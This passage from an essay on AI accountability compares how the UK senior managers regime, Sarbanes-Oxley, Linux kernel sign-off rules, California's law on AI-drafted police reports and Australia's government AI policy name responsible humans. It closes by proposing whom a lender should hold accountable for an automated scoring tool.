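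One uncertainty is which manager is accountable. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the regulators see no need for a dedicated AI role and that attention will probably fall on the head of operations. This seems awkward for a lender, because the head of operations may keep the scoring software running while somebody else decides whom to lend to. If the software turns away good applicants, each can blame the other, and the problem of many hands recurs among senior managers.

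The other is how much the manager has to do. Sheldon Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA's board, arranges the possibilities by what is left for the human:

- **Operator:** a person does the work and uses AI as a tool.
- **Collaborator:** the person and the AI plan and act together.
- **Consultant:** the AI compares options and makes a recommendation, and the person decides.
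- **Approver:** the AI prepares an action and the person authorizes it.
- **Observer:** the AI acts continuously within agreed limits while the person monitors the results.

No firm told Mills that the accountability model should change. He agrees that it still applies, but expects accountability to become harder to trace as the human role moves closer to that of an observer, especially where models change over time and come from outside suppliers. The law firm CMS, in *The Mills Review*, calls the meaning of "reasonable steps" an open question.

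Suppose an AI agent adjusts the credit limits of 200,000 customers every night. No senior manager can approve each change, so reasonable steps might instead include capping how far a limit can move, comparing results across groups of customers, and having a tested way to switch the agent off. The law firm HSF Kramer draws similar advice from the review, telling firms to keep monitoring a system after launch, watch for drift and outliers, and have a way to escalate problems.

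The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by Latham & Watkins, lists governance and accountability among the three main subjects and predicts closer scrutiny. David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, thought the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). In late November the FCA added a page on AI agents. A firm's obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to the summary of that page in Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

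The regulator has made it clear that someone must be accountable, but has been much less clear about what would count as a good answer from that person. Some vagueness is defensible, because a fixed list of steps would soon become another compliance checklist, probably one completed by software. But a manager who can't tell how much is enough may respond by accumulating documents.

Britain is also making the regime lighter. The FCA confirmed a first set of changes in April 2026, which Katten's *Streamlining senior manager accountability* says reduce the burden on firms while keeping individual accountability. A later proposal would replace the regulator's approval of some senior managers with a notice from the company, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* worry that unsuitable people could be appointed. Each of those roles would still have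 a named person, but nobody outside the firm would have checked beforehand whether that person was fit for the job.

### Executives who sign the accounts

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It makes the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company vouch for its internal controls as well as its financial reports. They must certify the reports the company regularly files, stating that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that it presents the company's finances fairly. They also state that they are responsible for the internal controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving management.

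The statements about controls matter most for machine approval. No chief executive can check a million transactions, so a signature on the totals alone would mean little. By certifying the controls, the executive takes on a duty to find out how the totals were produced. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to US$1 million in fines and ten years in prison, and the maximums rise to US$5 million and twenty years if the false certification is willful.

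Those penalties have been hard to impose. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had admitted to the fraud. Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later a judge in a civil case, which requires less proof, ordered him to pay about US$2.9 billion.

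Many executives also ask their subordinates to sign similar statements before they sign their own. This can be useful if a division head's refusal to sign triggers an inquiry. But if everyone signs because everyone below has signed, each signature protects the people above from blame.

### Signed-off-by

No regulator oversees the volunteers and company employees who write the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, but each change they propose carries a tag reading "Signed-off-by", followed by a name and an email address. By adding the tag, the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license. Maintainers who pass the change along add their own tags, so anyone can later see who handled it.

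The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the Signed-off-by tag, because only a human can make the legal certification. The human submitter has to review all the AI-generated code, check the licensing, sign, and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An assistant must never send anything itself. When it finds a bug, it has to try to reproduce it, write and test a fix, and report what it couldn't test, which gives the signer more to check than a plausible patch.

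According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rule grew out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers. Sasha Levin, who wrote up the rule, did not promise to enforce it. Nobody can tell from a tag whether the signer read the code. A maintainer can question the signer in public and, if the answers are poor, ignore that person's next patch. This is a real consequence for someone whose career depends on kernel work, but it would have little effect on a stranger with a disposable email address.

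The developers have argued more about naming the tool than about naming the human. They first asked contributors to identify the AI model in a separate "Assisted-by" tag. In July 2026, Christian Brauner objected that this gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information, and he proposed the bare label "LLM" (Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*). Another developer wanted to remove the attribution requirement. The current document has no attribution section, but the human's duties have not changed.

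### Police reports drafted by AI

California has reasons to want the tool named as well. Some police departments use software that drafts an officer's report from body-camera footage. In October 2025 California became the first American state to require officers to disclose this publicly, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires police agencies to adopt a policy under which:

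- the report identifies every AI program that helped write it
- the officer signs to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.

The agency also has to keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, although only the signed report counts as the officer's statement. It must also keep a record of who used the software and which footage the software processed.

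Keeping the software's draft of a police report helps hold the officer who signs the report accountable. If the report says a suspect reached into a jacket, and the footage is too dark to show it, a defense lawyer can compare the report with the draft. If the officer added the sentence, it presumably comes from memory. If the software wrote it and the officer left it in, the lawyer can ask whether the officer saw it happen or merely didn't notice the line. Without the draft, the officer could give whichever answer was convenient. The digital rights group EFF argues that the technology is designed to obscure which parts came from the officer.

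The comparison has the same weakness as an override rate, since an unchanged draft may have been accurate. The statute also sets no minimum time for officers to check the draft. Each signature covers only one report, so if the software regularly invents details such as jackets, each officer who signs will answer for their own case, but the law requires no named person to answer for buying the software. Still, a court will hear some of these cases, and the lender's reviewers never had to face an independent forum.

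### Owners of government AI in Australia

Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) requires most federal agencies to designate someone to be accountable for each AI use that the policy covers. The current version has been in force since 15 December 2025. The Digital Transformation Agency, which issued the policy, gives the details in its *Standard for accountability*.

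An "accountable official" answers for how the agency carries out the policy, and an "accountable use case owner" answers for a particular system. The owner must assess the system's impact, monitor it, and reassess it when necessary. The agency keeps a register with the owner's name and email address, a description of the system, and its risk rating. It must send the register to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. It must also report any new high-risk use, though under the standard this isn't meant to prevent the agency from going ahead.

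This arrangement meets the conditions about designation and records well, but it is less certain to meet the one about power. The standard expects owners of high-risk systems to be able to manage risks, but it doesn't expressly let them switch a system off. Agencies may split the owner's accountability between business and technology staff, and the owner may delegate the actions. Splitting accountability is sensible because few people understand both the benefit rules and the software, but each person can then assume that the other has read the complaints.

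The Digital Transformation Agency itself uses this kind of pairing. Each of its computer systems has an owner, who identifies an executive sponsor for each AI use, and the two share responsibility. The sponsor is senior enough to get things changed, provided the owner is willing to report bad news.

The forum is the weakest part, because the register goes to another government agency and the standard has no procedure for members of the public to question the owner. Even if the policy had covered Robodebt, the only change would probably have been that the scheme had an owner with a valid email address.

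### Does naming someone change what they do?

The best evidence comes from auditing, where Britain and the United States introduced similar rules about eight years apart. Britain began requiring the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report in their own name. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (2013), by Joseph Carcello and Chan Li, examined the results. Companies made fewer of the unusual accounting adjustments that can hide poor results, and fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target. Auditors issued more qualified opinions, meaning that they had reservations about the accounts. Audits also became more expensive. The change came during a financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful, so Carcello and Li also compared British companies with companies elsewhere.

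American audit firms have had to name the partner since 2017, but Lauren Cunningham and colleagues found little sign of better audits in *What's in a Name?* (2019). This may be because the American partner's name goes on a separate form that investors have to look up, whereas the British partner signs the report itself. American partners also already faced inspections and lawsuits, so the name may have added little. Another possible reason is that the study covered the rule's early effects. A reasonable reading of the two studies is that a name helps when it changes what the person has to do or fear, and publishing it in a database may change neither.

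In an older laboratory study, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students performed simulated flight tasks with a computer aid that was usually right. Some were told beforehand that they would have to justify their performance. Those who were accountable for their accuracy, or for their overall performance, missed fewer problems that the aid had failed to report and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. So it matters what people have to justify, and the monthly scorecards that Cigna's doctors received measured speed.

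*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, reports that people think more carefully when they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know, and which cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision. They tend to say what the audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and to defend what they have already done if they learn about the audience only afterward. This supports naming the accountable person before a decision is made. It also suggests that a reviewer who answers only to the manager who bought the software will mostly learn to agree with the software.

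More recent evidence gives little reason to expect these benefits from a signature alone. A famous 2012 paper reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in. In 2020 the same researchers reported that they could not reproduce the effect, and the journal retracted the original in 2021 after outside researchers found evidence of fabricated data. The silent approvals that He and colleagues counted also had names attached.

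The PRA reported in 2020 that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought Britain's senior managers regime had improved behavior. Firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. I expect a regime with real fines to have some effect, but nobody could test that by exempting half the banks.

### Scapegoats, caution and signing in the dark

The first worry about naming someone is that the organization will choose someone expendable. A company could appoint a mid-level "AI accountability lead" with no budget and no authority over the people who buy software, and dismiss that person after the first scandal. The British regime partly avoids this problem by attaching responsibility to roles that already come with power. A simple test of any other arrangement is whether the named person has ever delayed or stopped a system, and what happened to them afterward.

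Named people may also become too cautious. Suppose a new scoring tool would prevent 300 wrongful refusals a year and cause 100 different ones. That is 200 fewer overall, but whoever approved the tool would hear only from the 100, because people don't complain about refusals they never received. That person might sensibly keep the old system. Albright's judges faced the same imbalance between visible and invisible mistakes. A forum can reduce the problem by also asking about the harm the old system did, and by not blaming anyone who tested the new one properly. It probably can't eliminate the problem, because journalists and angry customers don't judge people by whether they took reasonable steps.

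The hardest objection is that people will have to sign for things nobody understands. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* asks whether a senior manager may rely on a general idea of how a tool works, without deeper knowledge of its more complex features. A general idea should be enough for most purposes, provided the manager knows whom the developers tested the tool on, how often it was wrong and about whom, what it does with missing information, and how to turn it off. The manager doesn't need to know the model's weights. If nobody can supply the necessary facts, the manager can refuse to sign, and a signature has no value unless the manager is free to withhold it.

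Some harm will still occur that no reasonable test would have caught, and it may seem unjust to make a person answer for it. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, published in *Philosophy & Technology*, draws a useful distinction here between responsibility practices, which are everyday praise and blame, and accountability frameworks, which are systems of rules that a group or institution uses to encourage or penalize particular behavior. The paper argues that these frameworks can bring moral benefits that ordinary praise and blame can't, so organizations often have good moral reasons to adopt them.

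On this view, the lender can make an executive answer for the scoring tool without proving that the executive did anything wrong, because the executive accepted the role and its salary knowing what the role involved. Applicants get someone who has to explain and correct errors, which they need whether or not anybody was careless.

The argument easily justifies a duty to explain, to repair the damage and perhaps to give up a bonus, but it would be a poor justification for sending someone to prison. The British regime and Sarbanes-Oxley both reserve their personal penalties for people who were at fault.

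### Whom should the lender name?

The lender has five people who contributed to the refusals, and naming all of them for everything would only restore the problem of many hands. It makes more sense to name one person for each decision:

| Decision | Person to name | Power this person needs | What this person should be able to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the tool | The executive | To cancel the contract | Whom the tests covered, and what the tool does with a blank box |
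| The cut-off and the pace of review | The manager | To change both, and to suspend refusals | Who falls just below the cut-off, and why a minute is enough |
| An individual refusal | The reviewer, if given the file and enough time; otherwise the manager | To reverse the refusal | Which of the lender's criteria the applicant failed |
| A complaint | A head of complaints outside the manager's team | To reverse refusals and pause the software | What the people complaining have in common |

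It makes sense to name the executive for the purchase, even though the manager chose the tool, because the executive approved the program and told the regulator that a person reviewed every refusal. An executive who expected to defend that statement might have asked what the review consisted of. The engineer and the analyst would still have to supply the manual and the test results and answer the executive's questions about them. But they couldn't have stopped the lender from using the tool, so they shouldn't have to answer for it to a regulator.

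Whether the reviewer can reasonably be held accountable depends on how much review time the lender pays for. If the lender refuses 24,000 people a year, spending one minute on each case takes 400 hours, and spending five takes 2,000, or about one full-time job. A lender that won't pay for the longer reviews can let the reviewer keep clicking through cases quickly, but it should then name the manager as accountable for the individual refusals and stop telling the regulator that a person reviews them.

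The head of complaints might have made the most difference. The lender wrongly refused 1,100 applicants over a year, or about 92 a month. If only 5% of them had complained, the rate at which Cigna expected patients to appeal, the lender would have received about nine such complaints in the first two months, all from self-employed people. Someone reading them together could have noticed the pattern, paused the refusals and asked the vendor about blank boxes. A pause at that point would have come after about 180 wrongful refusals and prevented the other 900 or so.

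This only works if the head of complaints can pause the software without the manager's permission and reports to the board rather than the manager. The regulator would also need to see the complaints from time to time. Otherwise, a board that liked the year's fast approvals could ignore the head of complaints' analysis and leave the software running.
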